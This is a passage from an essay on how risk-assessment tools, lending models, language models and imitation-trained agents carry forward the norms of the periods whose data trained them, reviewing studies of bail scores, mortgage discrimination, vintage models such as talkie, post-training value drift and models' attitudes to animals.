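Some norms behind a tool may be older than any of its data. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces risk assessment to the 1920s and to the belief that most crime came from an inferior class of people, tainted from birth. That origin doesn't prove that present tools reflect that belief. But if some of it survives, for instance in the habit of treating risk as a property of the person, new data would not remove it.

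A fact can also become outdated because a norm changed. When the public stops regarding an act as a crime and police stop making arrests for it, rearrest rates fall, but an old tool still counts the act against people. Refitting the tool helps only if the new records come from after the change. In 2017 the Criminal Justice Agency announced that it was building its new tool on records from 2009 to 2015. Koepke and Robinson objected that these years included policing practices since ruled unconstitutional, and that the records ended before the city expanded supervised release in March 2016.

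### When judges ignore the score

Defenders can reply that reformers adopted many of these tools to break with the past. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that risk scores often came with the explicit goal of reducing incarceration. Koepke and Robinson count at least twenty laws in fourteen states that created or standardised pretrial scores from 2012 onwards. A score fitted to old data may overstate risk and still recommend release far more often than judges would.

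A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). If judges had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but 29% were released this way at the first bail decision. Stevenson found "only a trivial increase in pretrial release" overall, and some increase in missed court dates and pretrial crime. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

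Kentucky reverses O'Neil's contrast between evolving people and stuck machines, because the tool recommended the new policy while judges kept to the old one. A judge who knows better than a score can override it and protect a defendant from its errors, but a judge can also use overrides to preserve a norm that the legislature has voted to change. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk scores in sentencing was "highly variable" even in Virginia, whose tool has been praised as a national model. Because judges can ignore the scores this easily, the scores do little to lock in old norms or to reform them.

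Defenders can also point out that an outdated score can be replaced. New York eventually did this when the Criminal Justice Agency supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building a new algorithm (Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021). But no replacement can be fully current, because after a reform developers have to wait until enough defendants released under the new rules have finished their cases. A small county may wait years for a usable sample, which gives it a reason to borrow older data from elsewhere. Koepke and Robinson reviewed the main tools in 2018 and found that COMPAS relied on surveys from 2004 and 2005, Ohio's pretrial tool on cases from 2006 and 2007, and Florida's on data from three months of 2011. The Level of Service tools, among the most widely used in American corrections, were built on the histories of Canadian offenders.

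Stevenson and Cox wrote in 2026 that courts and parole authorities widely use risk scores for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and Sampson, in a February 2026 essay in Vital City, described their use as growing. Rules for checking the scores vary. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to validate the federal prison system's tool every year, while New York City could go far longer without updating its seventeen-year-old score.

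Checking a tool every year also does less than refitting it every year. Validation often tests whether people with high scores still get into trouble more often than people with low ones, and a tool can pass that test while overstating everybody's risk. In the Chicago study, the fuller model's accuracy in ranking people by risk barely declined between the two generations (from 0.730 to 0.712 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even though it overpredicted arrest by 56%. Checking the predicted level of risk requires data on outcomes, and judges' decisions still determine whose outcomes can be observed. D'Amour describes new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for evaluating tools under this condition and have tried in a real criminal justice setting.

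## Lending records and the people who were refused

Until the 1970s, many American mortgage lenders discounted a married woman's pay when working out how much a couple could borrow. They often counted half, or none if she was young enough to have children, because they assumed she would soon stop working. Some wanted a doctor's letter about birth control or sterility before counting her full pay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later Congress added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds.

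Suppose a husband earned $8,000 a year and his wife $6,000, and a lender offered couples two and a half times their income. They could borrow $35,000 if the lender counted both salaries in full, but only $27,500 if it counted half of hers, which might not have been enough for the house. A model trained to copy decisions made with this discount, with the two salaries as separate inputs, would learn to give a dollar of her pay half the weight of a dollar of his. The discount can also be built into the inputs. If the lender's files kept only the couple's "qualifying income" of $11,000, any model built on those files would start from a number that the old rule had already reduced.

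Redlining was the practice of refusing mortgages, or offering worse terms, in whole neighbourhoods, usually because Black people or immigrants lived there. The name comes from 1930s maps on which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, coloured the lowest-rated areas red. Historians disagree about how much these maps influenced lenders, but the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, openly treated a neighbourhood's racial mix as a risk. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made redlining illegal. A model trained to copy a redlining lender's decisions would learn to mark down applicants from certain addresses. Deleting race from the files would hardly change this, because address is a proxy for race.

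### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

A lender could instead train a model to predict default, but its records, like the courts' records, have selective labels, because they show repayment only for applicants who received loans. Reject inference means estimating whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so that the developer can fit the model to everyone who applied.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 couples in which both partners work apply for loans. The lender counts half of each wife's pay, approves 200 couples and refuses 800. Ten of the approved couples (5%) default. The lender now wants a model that refuses any group with an expected default rate above 10%, so the model's developer has to fill in the missing outcomes for the 800 refused couples.

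| Assumed default rate among the 800 refused | Defaults among the 800 | Defaults among all 1,000 | What the model recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the same as approved couples | 40 | 50 (5%) | Approve |
| 10%, twice as high | 80 | 90 (9%) | Approve |
| 15%, three times as high | 120 | 130 (13%) | Refuse |
| 100%, every refusal was right | 800 | 810 (81%) | Refuse |

Officers, like judges, sometimes notice things that the file leaves out, so there is some reason to assume a higher rate for refused applicants. But these officers refused most of the 800 because of a rule about wives, and the multiplier counts their refusals as evidence of risk. In this way, a developer who has never heard of the rule can build it into the model.

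All four assumptions fit the lender's records equally well, because the records contain the same 200 loans and ten defaults whichever one is true. So a lender can't learn from its own files that its refusals were mistaken. The files record a default when a couple can't repay a loan, but not that a refused couple would have repaid. If the developer picks the 15% assumption, the model refuses later couples too, so there are no new repayments to correct the assumption.

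Evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid has to come from outside the lender's usual records. A lender can approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it pays for any defaults. It can check how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but this fails if all the lenders follow the same norm. It can also compare strict and lenient officers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges, but this provides no evidence about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refused.

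### Copying underwriters or predicting default

Companies have built both kinds of model. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) describes software that GE used for mortgage insurance, which covers part of a lender's loss if a borrower defaults. Expert underwriters supplied example cases with their opinions, from which the software learned how much weight to give each fact. In its first month, working underwriters agreed with 98% of its recommendations to approve, and within two years it had handled about 800,000 applications.

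GE's team had considered scoring applicants on past borrowers' repayment. One of their objections was that such scores look backwards and can't easily account for expected changes in the economy, whereas an expert can. This is a fair point against treating imitation as the more backward-looking method. Experts can write new examples the day after a law changes, while new default records take years to accumulate, but this helps only if somebody asks the experts again. The team also designed the software so that managers could read and change what it had learned.

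Collins and colleagues trained a neural network on mortgage-insurance underwriters' past judgements. The underwriters often disagreed, and when the network disagreed with one of them, its answer was more consistent with the written guidelines. This resembles Goldberg's result with psychologists. A network trained on the lenders of 1970 would presumably have applied the half-pay rule more consistently than they did, which would have made things worse for working wives.

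Anyone who wants to copy lenders' decisions today has plenty of data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes US lenders report their applications and decisions, but the public files don't show who repaid. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) compares ways of removing bias from models of lending decisions, using 2,067,993 applications from 2018, of which lenders denied 6.5%.

A model trained to predict default doesn't copy the loan officers' idea of who deserves a loan. If working wives repay, the model can learn this, provided enough of them got loans. But it can still pick up the consequences of old decisions. When lenders avoid a neighbourhood, fewer people can buy there, prices fall, and owners have less wealth to draw on if they lose a job. These owners then do default more often, and a model that predicts this accurately carries the damage into new lending decisions, even if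 it never learned the lenders' opinion of the neighbourhood.

More powerful prediction doesn't necessarily help the groups that lenders used to exclude. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. A more flexible model can cause this by working out race from combinations of permitted facts, which the study calls triangulation, or by fitting the relation between income and risk more closely. For example, if risk rises steeply at low incomes but an old formula used a straight line, a better model raises the risk estimates for low earners, and one group may have more low earners than another. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps in interest rates mainly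 to this closer fit, which removing proxies for race would not fix.

### What happened when lenders automated

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* compares online lenders that rely on algorithms with traditional lenders. To separate discrimination from risk, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back many mortgages, take over the risk of default and charge lenders a set price for it. A lender therefore has no reason based on default risk to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same price category.

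Yet Latino and Black borrowers paid more, over $450 million a year in total. An earlier draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), had put the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases and 3.6 for refinancing, and the yearly cost at $765 million. In the published version, the algorithmic lenders' gaps were similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by the two companies, but smaller on FHA-insured loans made in 2009–2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018–2019. Removing the face-to-face meeting therefore narrowed the gap for only some borrowers. An algorithm that sets prices can also learn to charge more to people who don't compare offers, so these gaps need not come from copied norms.

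The best evidence that automation reduces discrimination comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US government program that supported small firms during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them and fixed their terms, so lenders had no reason to reject a firm because of its credit risk. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied small banks that automated their loan processing partway through the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks, from a starting share of 4.4%. With detailed controls for the loans and the firms, the effect was still 4.3 points.

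The online marketplace Lendio had also sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from conventional lenders, but there was no gap at the highly automated online lenders. Automation helped more in places with more racial animus, which suggests that it worked partly by taking decisions away from prejudiced staff. These lenders mostly automated paperwork, such as checking payrolls. Their software didn't learn whom to favour from earlier loan officers, so the study supports replacing human discretion but isn't evidence for software that imitates it.

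For ordinary mortgages, the results are mixed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, finds that applicants' risk explains most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of 1–2 percentage points remains, at least partly because of unobserved risk. ABA Banking Journal reports that unexplained denials were higher at online lenders than at traditional ones, the opposite of what biased human judgement would produce. By contrast, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. If human bias now plays a small part in mortgage denials, a model trained on recent decisions will inherit less of it than one trained on decisions from 1965.

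### Language models as underwriters

General-purpose language models were not fitted to a lender's files, but they will recommend loan decisions if asked. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, with the applicant labelled Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. The approval gap was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. All eight models in the study recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

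A lender would rarely tell a model an applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race only through names, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approval and 10 basis points in interest rates. Adding the instruction "use no bias" to the original prompts removed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points.

In a separate sample of approved loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. After adjusting for credit risk, the interest rates set by the real lenders didn't differ by race. GPT-4 Turbo's recommended rates didn't either when the prompt left out the borrower's race, but when the prompt included it, the model recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers. The model therefore distinguished by race where the lenders of 2022 did not, at least among people who got loans. Its recommendations showed no significant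 gap between men and women, and so no sign of the attitude that the 1974 Act was meant to end. But the prompts didn't test for that attitude directly, because they didn't mention marriage or list a wife's income separately.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better on similar tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed only the applicants' names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a racial gap that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

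The fair comparison is with the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found for names, not the 8.5 points they found for stated race. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 credit files, and their ranking test for lending was too imprecise to exclude a small penalty. They also didn't ask for interest rates, where the earlier models' gaps were most consistent. Still, their results don't support the idea that current models openly repeat the old pattern in approvals.

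A model can also give equal answers while representing race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 matched mortgage applications with Black-associated and white-associated names, and found no gap in its decisions. They then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of names, and added a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model processed an application. In the middle layers, this reversed nearly all approvals of applicants with white-associated names, but the opposite change had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite change had the larger effect. The added changes were 5 to 40 times as large as the natural difference, so the experiment doesn't show that race affects ordinary decisions. It does suggest that training had suppressed the association without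 erasing it.

Bias can also enter before the final decision. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on steps in mortgage processing, such as reading bank statements. When asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models flagged payments from people or companies with non-English names in 74% of cases. The question's wording encourages guessing, and flagging a deposit doesn't mean refusing the loan. But an applicant whose relatives have Chinese names might have to explain more deposits than other applicants, and an audit of approvals alone could miss this.

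### Enforcement and the rules of 2026

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reached a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over practices that involved both copied decisions and default records. The settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that the company designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model's recommendations. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them, and internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases.

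Until September 2017, the refinancing model also scored applicants by the average default rate at their college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, but agreed to test its models every year for unfair outcomes and to pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

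The settlement requires Earnest to ensure that no model it uses or designs will replicate the green-card rule. Even if the company dropped the rule, a new model trained on the old rejections could learn it again. Earnest must also keep records of each application and decision, and of the repayment history of approved loans. Those records will help an auditor find unequal treatment, but they can't show how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

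Federal rules have moved in the other direction. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, effective July 21. A lending practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same standard to everyone but harms one group more, without an adequate business reason. This would usually cover a model that has picked up an old norm through proxies, since nobody at the lender has to intend to discriminate. The bureau's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), presents the change as a clarification of what the Act requires.

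According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never before held that the Act doesn't authorise such claims, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* (2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and states can still apply their own laws. Massachusetts investigated Earnest under state consumer protection law and settled without suing, but it based several allegations, including the one about college default rates, on violations of the federal Act. A narrower reading of the Act could make similar cases harder to bring.

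The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have had little access to credit. NCLC's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), says the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs. These programs can produce repayment records for people whom a lender would otherwise have refused, records that reject inference has to guess.

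## How language models carry the norms of their training period

Language models learn mostly from text that doesn't record decisions, such as novels, newspapers and arguments, whereas courts and lenders keep files of similar decisions. Some of the writers followed the norms of their time and others rejected them. The training data of a model trained on everything printed before 1931 includes arguments both for and against equal pay, so it isn't obvious whose norms the model will reproduce. Bender, Gebru and colleagues predicted that language models would carry older understandings forward. Researchers can now test this prediction by training models on text from a single period.

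### Models that stop at a date

A vintage language model has learned only from text written before a chosen date. Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1913 is a poor substitute, though far cheaper, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A second model, which estimates when a text was written, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 produced text that the second model dated much like the real passages.

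Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 200 period passages reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Experts asked to pick out a real passage shown with three model answers chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The passages covered topics on which both attitudes and facts have changed, so the experts may have noticed differences in content as well as style.

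The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B is a family of vintage models with 4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. According to daily.dev, the models learned from 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Researchers could therefore compare a model whose training text ends before the First World War with one whose text ends after the Second. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made the models, write in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce a period's normative judgements more reliably, but their essay gives no measurements. ProgressGym also includes models trained on historical text, for testing ways to update a system's values.

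The larger talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that ordinary post-training data would have taught the model modern expectations of how a chatbot behaves, so they instead made examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

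Their separation of past and present is incomplete. After talkie was trained on the etiquette manuals, a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how well it followed instructions, and further training favoured the answers rated higher. Claude Opus 4.6 then held practice conversations with talkie. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic in some ways, and a smaller version spoke in listicles after the process. Later facts also got through the filter on the training text. The smaller version learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some later norms may have got through in the same way.

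### What talkie answers to moral questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twelve contested moral questions. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which each model had to complete with a one-word judgement and then a short reason. They drew 25 answers per question and, where they could, kept one that matched the model's most frequent judgement.

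In these answers, talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", giving the reason that no punishment could be too severe for such a crime. It also called hitting a child who misbehaves "justifiable", on the grounds that this prevents worse behaviour. It called marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve questions.

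The difference on ten out of twelve questions probably overstates how much the two models' norms typically differ. Yakura and colleagues looked for contested topics, and they took four of the questions from a list ranked by how far American opinion had moved. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two options because it had avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early answers. And talkie's answers were split on euthanasia and on hitting children.

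We might expect a split like this from a corpus that contains both sides of an argument. A chatbot set to give its most likely answer would hide the split, as the bank's model hid the split in the officers' decisions.

No surveys from 1930 cover these topics, so the researchers compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest available polls. Talkie leaned the same way as the public on five of the eight questions that Gallup first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. Coin tosses would have a 36% chance of matching on at least five. Some of the polls came decades after talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. Talkie's norms clearly differ from GPT-5.5's, but there is little evidence that they match those of the public in 1930.

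They may not match even if the training worked perfectly, because talkie would then copy the norms of people who got into print rather than those of the whole public. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions. Göttlich and colleagues pass on a similar warning about which documents archives kept and which were later digitised.

The study also included a preregistered trial with 240 participants living in the US or the UK. About half talked with talkie and the rest with GPT-5.5, and then they tried to predict their model's verdicts on four of the questions. Before and after these tasks, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among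 the others. Ratings of people today didn't change significantly in either group.

Before the conversations, participants believed that people used to value goodness more. After talking with talkie, they no longer believed this on average. They apparently found its norms worse than they had expected. But they knew which period it came from, and they often asked about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which the differences are easiest to see. The trial also measured their views within minutes. It shows how people today react to talkie, but not how closely talkie resembles 1930.

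GPT-5.5 is also a much more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, with the same design and amount of compute, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it for a closer comparison. Yakura and colleagues' appendices are also inconsistent about whether the talkie they used had been instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether Claude influenced the verdicts.

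### Novels from seven decades

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels, mostly bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned separate copies of three modern models on each decade's books. Each copy then completed sentences, such as one about the CEO of a company where the speaker has an interview. GPT-4 sorted the answers by the group they mentioned. The table gives shares of 50 answers per prompt from one of the models, Llama 3 70B.

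| What the model's answer mentioned | 1950s books | 1970s books | 1990s books | 2010s books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman as CEO | 8% | 8% | 12% | 22% |
| A same-sex partner for an engaged woman | 2% | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| A Black mathematician | 28% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| Islam, for someone defacing a monument | 22% | 18% | 26% | 48% |

Many people would call the changes in the first two rows progress, but those in the last two were for the worse. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the change in the last row to attitudes after the September 11 attacks. If the pattern is real, training a model on text from a later decade can replace one prejudice with another.

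The individual figures are uncertain. The number of answers with a female CEO rose from four in 50 to eleven, all for a single prompt. The model fine-tuned on 1950s bestsellers mentioned Black mathematicians in 28% of answers and white ones in 20%, but those books are unlikely to have featured more Black mathematicians than white ones. Some of this may come from what Llama had learned before fine-tuning.

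Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the books shaped the results, because three different models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. But all three had learned from modern text first, and experts in Underwood and colleagues' test could still often tell a fine-tuned modern model's writing from real period text. A novelist who makes a CEO male also isn't necessarily saying that women shouldn't run companies. Madhusudan and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence that models pick up a period's associations than that they pick up its norms.

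### How post-training changes a model's values

Today's chatbots are trained mostly on recent text and then go through post-training. One could object that old norms in the text hardly matter, because post-training replaces them with the developer's current ones.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens. They tested four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families at many points during post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

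Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. This stage had the largest effect. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of artificial examples that lean towards supporting immigration, neutral answers barely increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points.

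People typically use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it views on immigration. The model copied GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides along with its way of answering questions. A norm can pass from one model to another this way without anyone choosing it.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers marked as better and worse. With two common datasets, it usually changed the models' positions little, although one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the answers in each pair differed mostly in style, so they contained little information about values. When the researchers made pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one method changed the models' positions substantially and another hardly did.

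These results partly support the objection, since a modest number of examples can quickly change what a model says about a moral question. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and others that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, a much larger system. But Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, so they can't say how much the original text still influences a model after its answers change. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment suggests that some of that influence can remain.

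Delphi, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model moral judgement directly. Its makers trained it to judge short descriptions of actions, using about 1.7 million moral verdicts, largely from American crowd workers. Zeerak Talat and other critics objected that pooled opinions don't establish what is right, and that a system that gives verdicts is making normative claims even if its makers call it descriptive. Delphi's makers replied that it was a research prototype for studying how people judge, not an authority to consult, and that other AI systems were already making morally loaded decisions.

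In 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to match the principles of the demographic groups that had supplied the verdicts. This fits the makers' account of Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments. Anyone who treated Delphi as an authority would therefore have been applying the norms of a particular group of workers from around 2020.

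### Whose present?

Current models don't simply reproduce the average views of the public either. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenarios and asked how wrong each action was, from 0 to 4. The scenarios are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenarios for a study published in 2015.

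On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, as in a scenario where an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Models from the same company also tended to resemble one another. This suggests that post-training has an effect, since the big developers all draw heavily on web text. But Kirgis can't identify which stage of training causes the differences, and the survey was about ten years old when he made the comparison. He suggests that loyalty may score low because developers train models to be honest, which can conflict with covering for one's group.

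If post-training does replace the norms in the text, the model still carries the norms of one period, the present. Those norms also belong to a small group: the people who write the examples and principles, and the people whose answers they copy. Replacing the norms of 1930 with those of 2026 removes the errors that people have already noticed, but not the errors that developers share with everyone around them, unless developers deliberately train a model to look for such errors.

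### Animals as a possible blind spot

Nobody can be sure what later generations will condemn about the present. The treatment of animals is one candidate, because some philosophers already regard it as a serious wrong while most people accept it. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals a year, according to *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). If models mainly copy present norms, we would expect them to object to the uses of animals that are already controversial and accept the rest.

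Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as a buyer's praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified each statement as speciesist (discriminating by species) or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. The 86% doesn't show much skill, because every statement was meant to be speciesist and a model that labeled them all that way would have scored 100%. There is also no human figure to compare with the 34%.

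The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. The researchers point out that this ordering broadly follows current Western norms. In a smaller test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They refused or objected in 95% of cases when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but approved or did not object in 59% of cases when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

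Other results don't fit the idea that models simply copy human attitudes. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, the models expressed less speciesist views than a sample of Americans. When told that a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, the models had no preference about which to save, whereas people favoured the human. Yet when choosing which boat to save, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed. Newer models weren't consistently more critical of animal use. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

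A model's stated views may also differ from what it does when it acts for someone. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, book outings for customers who didn't mention animals. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. Choosing at random would have avoided options harmful to animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%.

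The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so these low scores don't prove that the models undervalue animals. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but the study has no human comparison. Earlier research on tourists, which Brazilek and colleagues cite, found that people report concern for animals in surveys but still choose harmful attractions. An agent trained on people's bookings would therefore learn different norms from one trained on their survey answers.

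The results for individual activities look more like copied norms. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time, and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (rank correlation 0.58). There were only thirteen scenarios, and they differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that a model learns to object where many writers already do. If so, campaigners would have to change what people write about camel rides before models trained on that writing would avoid the rides.

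The models' behaviour was nevertheless easy to change. Brazilek and colleagues replaced the neutral instructions with a description of a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The share of bookings that avoided harm rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, reaching 94% for Claude Opus 4.8. A norm that a company can override with a few sentences isn't locked in, at least not within the model. But someone at the company must hold the newer norm, or see a reason to adopt it, before writing those sentences.

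## Agents trained to copy human work

An agent can learn a job from records of the people who do it. Suppose a retailer's clerks handle refund requests. The written policy is only that customers get their money back if they return an item within 30 days with proof of purchase. But the clerks also read the customer's message, look up earlier orders, decide whether to ask for a photograph of the damage, and sometimes hand the case to a supervisor. Nobody has written down how they make these choices, so the retailer records them at work and trains an agent to do the same. Real companies have begun to record their staff for this kind of training.

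### Recording, fitting and acting

Behaviour cloning starts with software that records what was on a clerk's screen and what the clerk did next. The developer then fits a model to these pairs, using the same objective as the medical school's copy of its panel. Once deployed, the agent reads the screen, picks a likely action, such as clicking "approve", and carries it out. It repeats this with each new screen until the case is closed.

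*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for agents that operate ordinary computers. The researchers' software ran in the background on people's own machines and recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard during 22,625 tasks. A typical task produced thousands of signals, which the researchers condensed into about 19 actions, such as a click or a typed phrase. Just before a click, the pointer is already on the correct button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is. The researchers therefore paired each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move.

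Training on screens and actions alone produced a success rate of only 4.4% on a standard set of computer tasks. Wang and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a reason for each recorded action and flag steps that looked wrong or redundant. They did not train on the flagged steps. Their best agent reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test, but they had also changed other parts of the training.

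These reasons are guesses, because the people who did the tasks didn't supply them. If a clerk refuses a refund because the customer was rude, a model that sees only the screen may write that the item showed signs of wear. The agent then learns a more respectable reason than the one the clerk had. The filter could also remove something worth copying, such as a clerk's phone call to a confused customer, because the task didn't strictly need it.

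### How small errors add up

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a credit model's error on one application doesn't make the next one harder. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order, every later screen belongs to the wrong case. The records it was trained on contain little about how to recover, because the clerks who produced them were rarely in that situation.

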